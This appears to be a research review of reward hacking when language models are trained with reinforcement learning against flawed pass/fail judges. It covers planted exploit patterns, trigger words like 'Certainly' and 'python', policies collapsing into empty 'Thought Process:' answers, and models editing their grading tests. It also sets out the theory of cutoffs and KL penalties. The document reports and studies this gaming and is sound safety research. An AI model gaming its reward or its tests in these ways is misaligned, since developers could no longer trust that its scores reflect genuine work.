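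The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, trained on math problems with whole-number answers. The judge's yes-or-no verdict was the only training reward, with no KL penalty. A rule-based checker hidden from the policy computed the true reward.

The policy almost never produced the 14 families of patterns under study, so Lyu and colleagues planted them. Before GRPO, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples, mostly its own correct answers, and replaced some of these with the patterns. Each family's dose was 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated the doses across three starting policies so that every family received each dose once. Changing the dose did not change a judge's false-positive rate on a pattern, so the design separates the two factors that make up exposure.

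They then carried out 36 main GRPO runs with seven judges:

- 24 runs crossed four judges with hard and easy problems and the three starting policies.
- 9 runs used three other judges on hard problems, to test whether the predictions carried over.
- 3 control runs used a policy fine-tuned without any planted patterns.

Problems counted as hard if the original policy had solved them in one or two of eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved them in five to seven. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight outputs for each of 32 prompts per step. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers of that kind accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

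The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of the pattern's false-positive rate and its rate of production. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and the highest rate of production in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

The false-positive rate was still good at identifying which patterns were exploited at all. In the 24 core runs, it scored 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Exposure had a clearer advantage in identifying which flaw was found first.

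The judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned from another to grade more accurately, was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, while the original was 93.3% accurate. Yet on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

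The 12 runs are not fully independent because they share three starting policies. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more, each from its own starting policy and with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different patterns would be exploited first, and they recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern correctly in all six runs. In four, the policy produced that pattern 3.6 to 5.6 times as often as the other, though the judge accepted it at a lower rate. In the remaining two, the pattern exploited first was the rarer one, but the judge accepted it at three times the rate of the other.

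Exposure also predicted when exploitation would occur. Across the main runs, halving exposure roughly doubled the number of steps before exploitation, as expected if a pattern must be rewarded a roughly fixed number of times before the policy exploits it. The exploited patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by that point.

In four further runs, a rule blocked one pattern. In two of them, blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate did not change the winner. In the other two, blocking the winner delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, and the policy then exploited something else. Exposure identified the winner in three of the four runs. In the fourth, it pointed to a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the policy's outputs in general, and that pattern never became more common.

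### Why did exploitation occur only on hard prompts?

In the main runs, the policy exploited flaws only on hard problems. Among the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in difficulty, it exploited a flaw on just the hard problems in 7 pairs and on just the easy problems in none. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4, but the policy did not exploit them.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the advantage. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted 19% to 23% of outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one.

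The growth rule gives a further reason, since a type of answer spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average output. A pattern with a 61% acceptance rate is accepted far more often than honest attempts at hard problems, but no more often than the average answer to easy ones, where its rejections cancel out its rewards. Consistent with this, subtracting the policy's overall acceptance rate from the pattern's false-positive rate raised the exposure measure's score from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly because the measure no longer flagged the patterns on easy problems. The hard and easy problems partly came from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.

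This complicates the choice of a cutoff. Raising the vaccine judge's pass mark from 7 to 9 would reject some false positives, but it would also make honest passes rarer, and each remaining false positive would receive a larger advantage. The stricter mark would help if it reduced false positives faster than honest passes.

### Can another flaw take over later?

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first flaw found. In six of the study's runs, a second pattern also met the test for exploitation, and each time the judge had a higher false-positive rate on the second pattern than on the first.

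The growth rule explains the order in which flaws are found. At first, most of a group consists of honest attempts at hard problems, which the judge accepts about a fifth of the time. It accepts almost any flaw more often than that, so the flaw that collects rewards fastest spreads first. Once that flaw fills most of the group, the average acceptance rate approaches the flaw's own rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can still spread.

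In one run with two planted patterns, the policy began exploiting "{", which had a false-positive rate of 69%, at step 40. It began exploiting "Thought process:", which had a rate of 86%, at step 50, and by step 300 this pattern had replaced "{". In another run with the same pair, the two exploits began 130 steps apart. The better pattern can take over only if the policy keeps producing it in the meantime. In the run with the false claims and the empty explanations, the explanations disappeared from the policy's outputs before training could reinforce them, and the policy kept exploiting the claims.

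### What about larger models and longer runs?

The study's main limitation is that the patterns had to be planted. Of 174,760 outputs from the original policy, only 19 belonged to any of the 14 families. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have produced an exposure below 0.03, about 70 times lower than the exposure of any pattern the policy exploited first. The three control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

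The policy might eventually find the flaw in a longer run. Extending the study's fitted relationship between exposure and time down to an exposure of 0.03 gives roughly 10,000 steps. This is a rough guess because it is far outside the range of the data. The policy might also stop producing the pattern or get better at the problems before then.

Other policies have found flaws much sooner without any planting. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a fine-tuned judge, and Gupta and Joshi estimate that its reward diverged from the true reward near step 450. They also describe an experiment with a yes/no judge in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that took hold within about 170 steps. Zhao and colleagues first noticed the weakness for openers like "Thought process:" when one of their training runs, against a 72-billion-parameter judge, collapsed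 into them. So the very low natural rates are specific to one small policy and one list of patterns.

A policy's size alone doesn't determine how likely it is to find a flaw. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models arithmetic puzzles and let them edit the tests that graded them. Only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned other models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After that, two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated in 80% to 90% of outputs at their peak, while a Llama model of similar size hardly cheated. Training data copied from another model can evidently have, by accident, the same effect that Lyu and colleagues produced deliberately.

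There is less evidence from larger policies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the criteria for which a policy newly gained credit from a weak medical judge. The share credited wrongly started at about 39% and rose by about 25 points. The pattern was the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for a smaller one. A stronger policy solves more problems legitimately, which reduces the advantage of an exploit, but developers then tend to give it harder problems.

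The timing rule may not carry over to other training set-ups. In 325 runs with two sizes of Qwen model, Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial rate of cheating sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its outputs cheated. Policies reached that point sooner when more outputs were sampled per prompt. If 0.5% of outputs exploit a flaw, a group of 16 contains at least one about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 27% of the time. Presenting easy problems first also tended to make cheating spread faster, possibly because this left the hard problems together at the end, when few honest solutions competed with the exploit. Lyu and colleagues kept these settings fixed, so their results are better evidence for the order in which a policy finds flaws than for when it finds them.

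A policy might also sample a rare flaw now and then without learning to exploit it. He et al. found that GRPO seldom raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs in a group, even though the checker had accepted them. The same may hold for false positives.

The biases that a cutoff is meant to control are usually common. A policy uses headings all the time, though it may never write a lone "{". In the medical example, where nobody planted a flaw, 5% of outputs are wrong answers with headings and the judge passes 60% of them, so the exposure at 256 outputs per step is 7.7. That is four times the lowest exposure at which the policy exploited a pattern in Lyu and colleagues' main runs.

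Wang and colleagues give some support for this from ordinary stylistic features. Their policy learned to exploit an added bonus in six of eight settings, taking between 68 and 478 steps without any planting. It learned faster when the rewarded feature already tended to accompany good answers. They attribute its failure to learn in the other two settings to the rarity of the feature and too few training steps. Their reward was a graded score, so these runs show how easily a policy finds a common bias, but not whether a cutoff would have slowed it down.

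## What happens to a policy trained against a flawed pass/fail judge?

Once a policy has found a flaw in its judge, the damage can range from slightly slower learning to a policy that answers nearly every question with the same two words. The judge's overall error rate explains little of this variation, and whether the policy can cause the errors matters more.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a judge's errors random if they depend only on whether the output is good or bad. For example, a judge might pass every bad output with the same 20% probability. Errors are systematic if they depend on the prompt and on features of the output, such as its length or a particular word. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but it can't change the chance of a random error without changing whether the output is good or bad.

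### Random errors and the number J

Let $r^*$ be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs that pass, and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate, the share of good outputs that fail. A bad output then passes with probability $\rho^+$ and a good one with probability $1-\rho^-$. One formula covers both:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

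J is the probability that the judge passes a good output minus the probability that it passes a bad one. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often, and negative for one that passes bad outputs more often.

Good and bad outputs both receive the $\rho^+$ term, so it is also part of the group's average reward. As Gupta and Joshi explain, subtracting the average removes it:

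$$(\rho^+ + J\,r^*) - (\rho^+ + J\,\bar r^*) = J\,(r^* - \bar r^*)$$

where $\bar r^*$ is the share of good outputs. Suppose a judge passes 20% of bad outputs and fails 10% of good ones, so J is 0.7. If half the outputs are good, 55% of them pass. A good output then earns 0.35 more than the average and a bad one 0.35 less, compared with 0.5 under a perfect judge. The policy learns in the right direction from a signal that is 70% as strong. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the strength again, but not the direction.

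Rad and colleagues work out where this leads. If *b* is the share of bad outputs, their simplest model of GRPO gives

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. Bad outputs die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. At exactly zero, training has no systematic effect. As long as J is positive, random errors change how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up.

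To test the effect of a flawed judge, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, with no KL penalty.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
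| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction of learning matched the sign of J in every row. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up with the clean one.

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. At the start, when about 87% of programs were wrong, the judge with only false negatives passed about 4% of outputs and the judge with only false positives passed about 74%. The standard deviations were therefore 0.19 and 0.44, and dividing by the smaller one gives the judge with only false negatives larger updates. The difference is smaller with real groups of eight, since many groups contain no pass. Near the end of training, the formula predicts larger updates for the judge with only false positives, but none of these runs got close to that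 stage.

Random errors can also lower the final accuracy. Rad and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty, and a smaller J weakens that pull. Some models also tolerate noise much less well than one would expect from J. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flips on only 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4.

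### What changes when the policy can trigger the error?

J depends on which outputs the policy currently produces. In the medical example, the judge initially passed 95% of sound answers and about 5% of wrong ones, so J was 0.90. If every wrong answer had headings, 60% of them would pass and J would be 0.35. If the policy's only wrong answers were the kind that always pass, J would be −0.05, even though the judge had not changed. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift during training, in which case their formula gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

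Egashira and colleagues studied this drift by planting errors in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and at each step the model produced four outputs for each of 64 problems. In one setting, the checker passed any output that contained the word "Certainly", whether or not the answer was right, and in another it did the same for "python".

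They group the results by what happened to the true reward. Training was delayed if the policy learned more slowly but ended near the accuracy it would have reached with a perfect checker. It reached a plateau if accuracy rose and then stalled well below that level, and it collapsed if accuracy eventually fell. On 500 new problems, the trained policies scored as follows:

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
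|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Fails a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Fails correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| Passes anything with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Passes anything with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

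OLMo's 80.0% is 13 points below its result with a perfect checker, so "delayed" understates the shortfall. The plateaus may also reflect less learning than they appear to. The untrained Qwen model already scored 53.3% with less random sampling, so some of Qwen's rise to 64.3% may come from more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because a policy earns more reward by avoiding them. In the most extreme test, the checker failed every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. The policy can only learn this way if it can avoid the error. If a checker fails every answer to a certain kind of question, the policy learns nothing from those questions.

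### Why did "Certainly" cause a plateau and "python" a collapse?

Both words guaranteed a reward of 1, so the difference came from what the policies wrote along with them. Policies that used "Certainly" put it at the start and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Policies that used "python" wrote a short program and then made up its output, because they couldn't run code. For the problem above, one policy answered −33.0534 instead of the correct 79.637.

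The growth rule helps explain why each word spread. Suppose the policy settles on a style of answer before it does the arithmetic. The style with the trigger word always passes, while the ordinary style passes only when the sum is right, about 20% of the time at first. The trigger style therefore spreads until it fills nearly every group. Every output then passes, so all advantages are zero and accuracy stays near whatever that style can achieve. Made-up program outputs are almost never right, although answers that begin with "Certainly" can be.

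Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of sampled outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that output $y$ would have under a perfect checker. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are correct, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. If 30% of the answers with the trigger are correct, the conditional advantage is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.25. If 10% are correct, it is −0.25.

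To test the idea, they chose 51 three-word phrases that the starting OLMo model used in 5% to 15% of its outputs, and trained a separate policy with each phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
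| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that tended to accompany correct answers led to plateaus, even when they were fairly rare at first, because training on correct answers made them more common. Phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers led to collapse if they were common and did little if they were rare. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same conditional advantage, but "Let me verify" was rarer, and the policy dropped it before it could spread. In the "reason step by" run, the policy stopped answering and kept repeating its instructions, which contained the phrase. The checker accepted every phrase 100% of the time, so a phrase's exposure depended only on its starting frequency.

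The same word can be harmless for a different policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker had no flaw. OLMo3-32B, despite its size, also reached a plateau with "Certainly" and collapsed with "python".

A bonus for headings is more like "Certainly" than "python", since an explanation of vaccines can be sound with or without headings. The vaccine judge would also remain somewhat useful after every answer had headings, because one extra point cannot lift a very bad answer over the cutoff. A developer would have trouble predicting the outcome for subtler biases, because calculating the conditional advantage requires a true reward, which developers who rely on a judge usually lack.

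### What if the trigger works only some of the time?

A real judge's bias rarely takes effect every time, so Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiments with triggers that worked only 80% or 50% of the time.

With "Certainly", the policies did better as the trigger became less reliable. The formula for J may explain why. Once every output contains the word, correct answers always pass. If wrong answers pass 80% of the time, J is 0.2 and the policy can still learn slowly. If they pass 50% of the time, J is 0.5. If the trigger always works, J is 0 and learning stops.

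With "python" at 80%, training was much slower, but neither policy collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, started to recover after about 100 steps, and ended lower than with clean training. At 50%, neither policy exploited the word, and both learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

This fits the growth rule too. Made-up program outputs passed about as often as the trigger worked, while runs with a perfect checker showed that honest arithmetic could eventually pass more than 80% of the time. An exploit that works half the time loses its advantage once the policy's overall pass rate exceeds 50%. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that was too low. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because conditional advantage depends on the true reward, not on how often the trigger works.

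### Does occasional access to a trusted checker help?

If a perfect checker is available but expensive, a developer could use it for only some of the training steps. In the runs that had reached a plateau, using the perfect checker once every 10 steps mostly turned the plateau into a delay. With "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the perfect checker on every second step.

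In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers. The flawed checker then passed every output, so the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect checker, which is why the result looked like a delay. A developer who later removed the perfect checker would have a policy that still produced the trigger in nearly every answer.

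### What about flaws that nobody planted?

Zhao and colleagues accidentally produced a collapse as complete as the one with "python". They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had the reference answers and returned a yes or no. They then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. Its entire response was "Thought Process:" for 94.3% of them, and most of the rest were similar openers with nothing after them. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

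An honest policy would have had to satisfy the judge on more than 90% of the questions to compete with that. An opener followed by a real solution might have led to a plateau, as "Certainly" did, but this judge accepted the opener alone. The training included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, but the policy still moved far from the starting model and collapsed.

Huang and colleagues compared rule-based and model-based checkers on mathematics problems with known answers. More than 99% of the answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set of problems, usually because the answer was in an unexpected format. Qwen2.5-7B trained with one of these checkers averaged 55.0% across six mathematics tests. When the researchers added a small language model to recheck the rejected answers, the average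 rose to 57.3%. More training did not close the gap, so false negatives can limit a policy's accuracy as well as delay its learning when the policy doesn't learn to avoid them.

The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to be a better checker. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. Yet the policy learned to exploit this more accurate checker. It averaged 55.6% at its best checkpoint, so most of the benefit of adding a model had disappeared. In a similar run, the policy did not exploit a checker that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning.

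### Why did leaky code tests do so little harm?

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a systematic flaw that raised the training reward without noticeably harming the policy. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass all of them. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 of the problems, using either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward, with five runs of 400 steps for each.

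The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the others. On 292 new problems, graded with the extra tests, they scored only 0.20 points lower, and the likely upper limit of the difference was 0.75 points. However, both groups had improved by only 2 to 3 points on new MBPP problems, so the flaw could not have undone much progress.

Some of the apparent false positives were not errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems such as faulty tests or invalid inputs.

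False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The flaw could have spread, because in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so all of the positive reinforcement went to those programs.

The main difference from the collapses is that these flaws did not carry over from one problem to another. "Certainly" worked on every sum and "Thought Process:" on almost every question, so each reward made the same trick more likely on other problems too. But a wrong program that passes three weak tests on one problem is no use on the next. Even on the problem with the most persistent false positives, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and Zhang found no sign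 that training had taught the policies to cheat.

On a leaky problem, a wrong program that always passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so training favors neither, and in the ideal case their proportions stay the same. The judge in Zhao and colleagues' run also gave correct answers full reward, but a stock opener was far easier to produce reliably than a correct answer.

Zhang repeated the experiment with small DeepSeek and Llama models, then trained both for 800 steps. The share of groups in which only false positives passed did not grow in either case, although the Llama runs were too noisy to rule out a rise of about four points. Larger policies might still learn general habits that help wrong programs pass weak tests, and longer programs would give them more room to do so. The Qwen policies trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse on new problems whose original tests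 were leaky, which hints at damage, but the DeepSeek policies trained the same way did 1.4 points better.

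## In theory, does a cutoff remove a judge's bias or only hide it?

A cutoff removes a judge's bias completely if the bias never lifts a bad output over the cutoff or keeps a good one below it. Viswanathan and colleagues prove this using two measures of a judge. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two outputs gets the higher score. Specificity is the probability that two equally good outputs get the same score.

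Their model assumes that quality comes in whole-number levels, $u(y) = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, and that the judge's score for output $y$ is

$$S(y) = d + g\,u(y) + b(y), \qquad |b(y)| < \frac{g}{2}$$

Here $d$ is a constant, $g$ is the gap in score between neighbouring levels, and $b(y)$ is the error. The error is a bias, although the paper calls it noise, because it is fixed for each output and a policy can learn to produce outputs that have it.

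Suppose output $y$ is better than output $y'$. Their quality differs by at least one level, so

$$S(y) - S(y') \ge g + b(y) - b(y') > g - \frac{g}{2} - \frac{g}{2} = 0$$

The judge always scores the better output higher, so its discriminative ability is perfect. Its specificity is imperfect because two equally good outputs can still get scores that differ by almost the whole gap $g$. Training on the raw score would reward that difference.

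Now suppose there are only two levels, bad and good, and the cutoff is halfway between their average scores. Every bad output scores less than half the gap between the averages above the bad average, so it fails. Every good output scores less than half that gap below the good average, so it passes. The reward is then 1 for every good output and 0 for every bad one, and both measures are perfect.

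For instance, if bad explanations of vaccines deserve a 5 and good ones an 8, a cutoff of 6.5 gives the right verdicts as long as the judge's scores are off by less than 1.5 points. If the judge adds a point for headings, a bad explanation gets a 6 and a good one a 9, so no verdict changes at that cutoff or at the developer's cutoff of 7. The policy may keep using headings, but training doesn't reward it for using more.

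A developer could try to get the same benefit by treating small differences in the raw score as ties, but Viswanathan and colleagues show that this works less well than a cutoff. If the bias is spread evenly over its allowed range and differences below a fraction ε of the gap count as ties, discriminative ability is $1 - \varepsilon^2/2$ and specificity is $\varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$. The average of the two peaks at 5/6, when ε is 2/3, while the cutoff scores 1 on both.

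### What does the proof assume?

Whether a cutoff removes a judge's bias depends mostly on the gap between quality levels. Of the four vaccine answers described earlier, B deserved a 6.2 and C a 7.4, so a one-point bonus was enough to change a verdict. If quality varies continuously, some answers will lie so close below the cutoff that a tiny bias can lift them over it. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that people can perceive only a limited number of differences in quality. That seems reasonable for a question like "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", but less so for an essay.

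The cutoff also has to suit the prompt, because both $d$ and $g$ can change from one prompt to the next in the model. If a judge gives good answers to a hard question a 6 and bad answers to an easy question a 7, no single cutoff works for both. When a cutoff falls within the scores of a group of equally good outputs, some pass and others fail. For evenly spread bias, the chance that two of them get different rewards is $\tfrac12 - 2z^2$, where $z$ is the distance from the cutoff to the group's average score, measured in gaps, so the chance is at most one half.

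A single cutoff can't separate more than two levels. If explanations deserve a 2, a 5 or an 8, a cutoff of 6.5 gives both lower levels a reward of 0, so a policy gains nothing by improving from 2 to 5. The paper conjectures that its results extend to several levels but doesn't prove it. It also assumes that the bias is equally variable at every level, which it calls doubtful in practice.

Finally, the limit on the bias has to hold for every output that training might reach. A developer might find no error above 1.5 points in a sample from the starting policy, but training moves the policy towards other outputs. A judge that accepts an answer consisting only of "Thought process:" might look accurate on any sample of ordinary answers.

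### What if some of the bias is larger?

Viswanathan and colleagues also consider bias that follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit. Let ρ be the gap divided by the standard deviation of the bias. With two levels and a cutoff at the midpoint, a share $\Phi(-\rho/2)$ of bad outputs pass and the same share of good outputs fail. The probability that a good output passes while a bad one fails is therefore

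$$\Phi(\rho/2)^2$$

For ρ = 4, the cutoff ranks 95.5% of such pairs correctly, and the raw score ranks 99.8% correctly. But the cutoff gives two equally good outputs the same score 95.6% of the time, while the raw score almost never does. The paper proves that the average of these two measures is higher with the cutoff for every ρ and every tolerance below one gap.

This result compares pairs of outputs from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover what happens once a policy trains on the reward. At ρ = 4, the judge passes 2.3% of bad outputs and gives each of them the same reward as a good output. To find out how many of these remain after training, we need the policy that optimizes the training objective.

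### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of weight β, training seeks the policy π that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the second sum is the KL divergence between the two. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the answer. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add a multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$ and set the result to zero:

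$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

For any positive β, this is the only optimum, because the objective is strictly concave, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) points out.

With a pass/fail reward, the exponential is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every passing output and 1 for every failing one. If the starting pass rate is $p_0$, the new pass rate is

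$$p = \frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p_0 + p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

As β approaches zero, the pass rate approaches 1. The passing outputs keep their original proportions, so the limit is the starting policy conditioned on passing. Each passing output is $1/p_0$ times as likely as before, so the limit's KL divergence from the starting policy is $-\log p_0$.

A developer could produce the same distribution without training by sampling from the starting policy and discarding whatever the judge rejects. False positives pass that filter, so the trained policy produces them too.

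How many bad outputs survive depends on how common good outputs were at the start. On a hard prompt where only 5% of outputs are good, for example, the judge with ρ = 4 passes 97.7% of the good outputs and 2.3% of the bad ones, or 4.9% and 2.2% of all outputs. In the limit, 31% of the policy's outputs are bad, although the judge classifies 97.7% of both good and bad outputs correctly.

The raw score would eventually do better here on quality. It multiplies the odds of a good output by $e^{g/\beta}$, which grows without limit as β shrinks, so the share of bad outputs falls toward zero. But the average bias also grows without limit. This comparison assumes that the policy can find good outputs as easily as biased ones, which Viswanathan and colleagues doubt.

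### How much bias does the cutoff leave?

The clearest case for comparing the two rewards is one where quality and bias are equally variable. Suppose both follow independent standard bell curves under the starting policy, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is their sum, and the cutoff is 2. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so

$$p_0 = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt2}\right) = 0.079$$

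The limiting policy has a KL divergence of $-\log 0.079 = 2.54$ nats. The average score among passing outputs is 2.64. Quality and bias each contribute an average of 1.32, because nothing in the model distinguishes them.

For the raw score, multiplying a standard bell curve by $e^{x/\beta}$ and rescaling moves its mean to $1/\beta$ without changing its shape. The means of quality and bias both shift by $1/\beta$, and the KL divergence is $1/\beta^2$.

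| β | Pass rate (pass/fail reward) | Mean quality and mean bias, each (pass/fail) | KL in nats (pass/fail) | Mean quality and mean bias, each (raw score) | KL in nats (raw score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 38.7% | 0.44 | 0.37 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 82.3% | 1.07 | 1.64 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 1.32 | 2.54 | 10 | 100 |
| towards 0 | towards 100% | 1.32 | 2.54 | no limit | no limit |

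The cutoff caps the bias but doesn't change its share of the gain. Half of every point gained comes from bias under either reward. The cutoff also caps quality, since an output that scores 2.1 would get no more reward for being better.

A stronger penalty on the raw score would also stop the bias from growing. At a KL divergence of 2.54 nats, the raw-score policy's mean quality and mean bias are both 1.59, while the pass/fail policy's mean quality is 1.32. About 20% of the raw-score policy's outputs still score below 2, but none of the pass/fail policy's do. So at the same KL divergence, the cutoff gives a more dependable minimum score but lower average quality. Its practical advantage is that the developer doesn't have to choose β carefully, because the ideal policy stops changing once every output passes.

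The equal shares come from the equal spreads. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, cover bell curves that can also be correlated. If quality has variance $a$, bias has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, then for a high cutoff quality makes up a share

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

of the average passing score. The same fraction applies to the gains from training on the raw score. It can even be negative. Suppose the bias varies more than the quality and tends to be largest on poor answers, perhaps because weak explanations come with the most elaborate layout. With $a = 0.36$, $b = 1$ and $c = -0.5$, the share is −0.39, so higher-scoring outputs are worse on average, and both rewards make the policy worse.

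In the original example with equal spreads, about 82% of the outputs that pass have a true quality below 2 and would have failed without the judge's bias. The cutoff hides this from the developer, who sees a pass rate close to 100%, just as with an unbiased judge. But an unbiased judge with the same cutoff would have left a policy with a mean quality of 2.37 instead of 1.32. Under the raw score with β = 0.1, the average score would have climbed from 0 to 20, which should make any developer suspicious. Recording the scores before the cutoff would restore some of that warning, though a score alone can't show how much of it is bias.

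### Why can the ceiling fail without a KL penalty?

Without a penalty, the objective is just the pass rate, and every policy that always passes reaches the maximum of 1. One such policy is the starting policy with its failures removed. Another gives only outputs with a quality of −3 and a bias of 5. Since both score 1, the result depends on the path training takes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that, without a penalty, maximizing the reward can collapse a policy onto a narrow set of outputs that exploit the reward's errors.

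There is some reason to expect the path to end near the safer policy. For any policy π that always passes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0^{\text{pass}}) - \log p_0$$

where $\pi_0^{\text{pass}}$ is the starting policy with its failures removed. The first term on the right is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi_0^{\text{pass}}$ is the always-passing policy closest to the start. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning tends towards this closest solution even without a penalty, because it only reweights outputs that the policy already produces. They prove it in a simplified setting.

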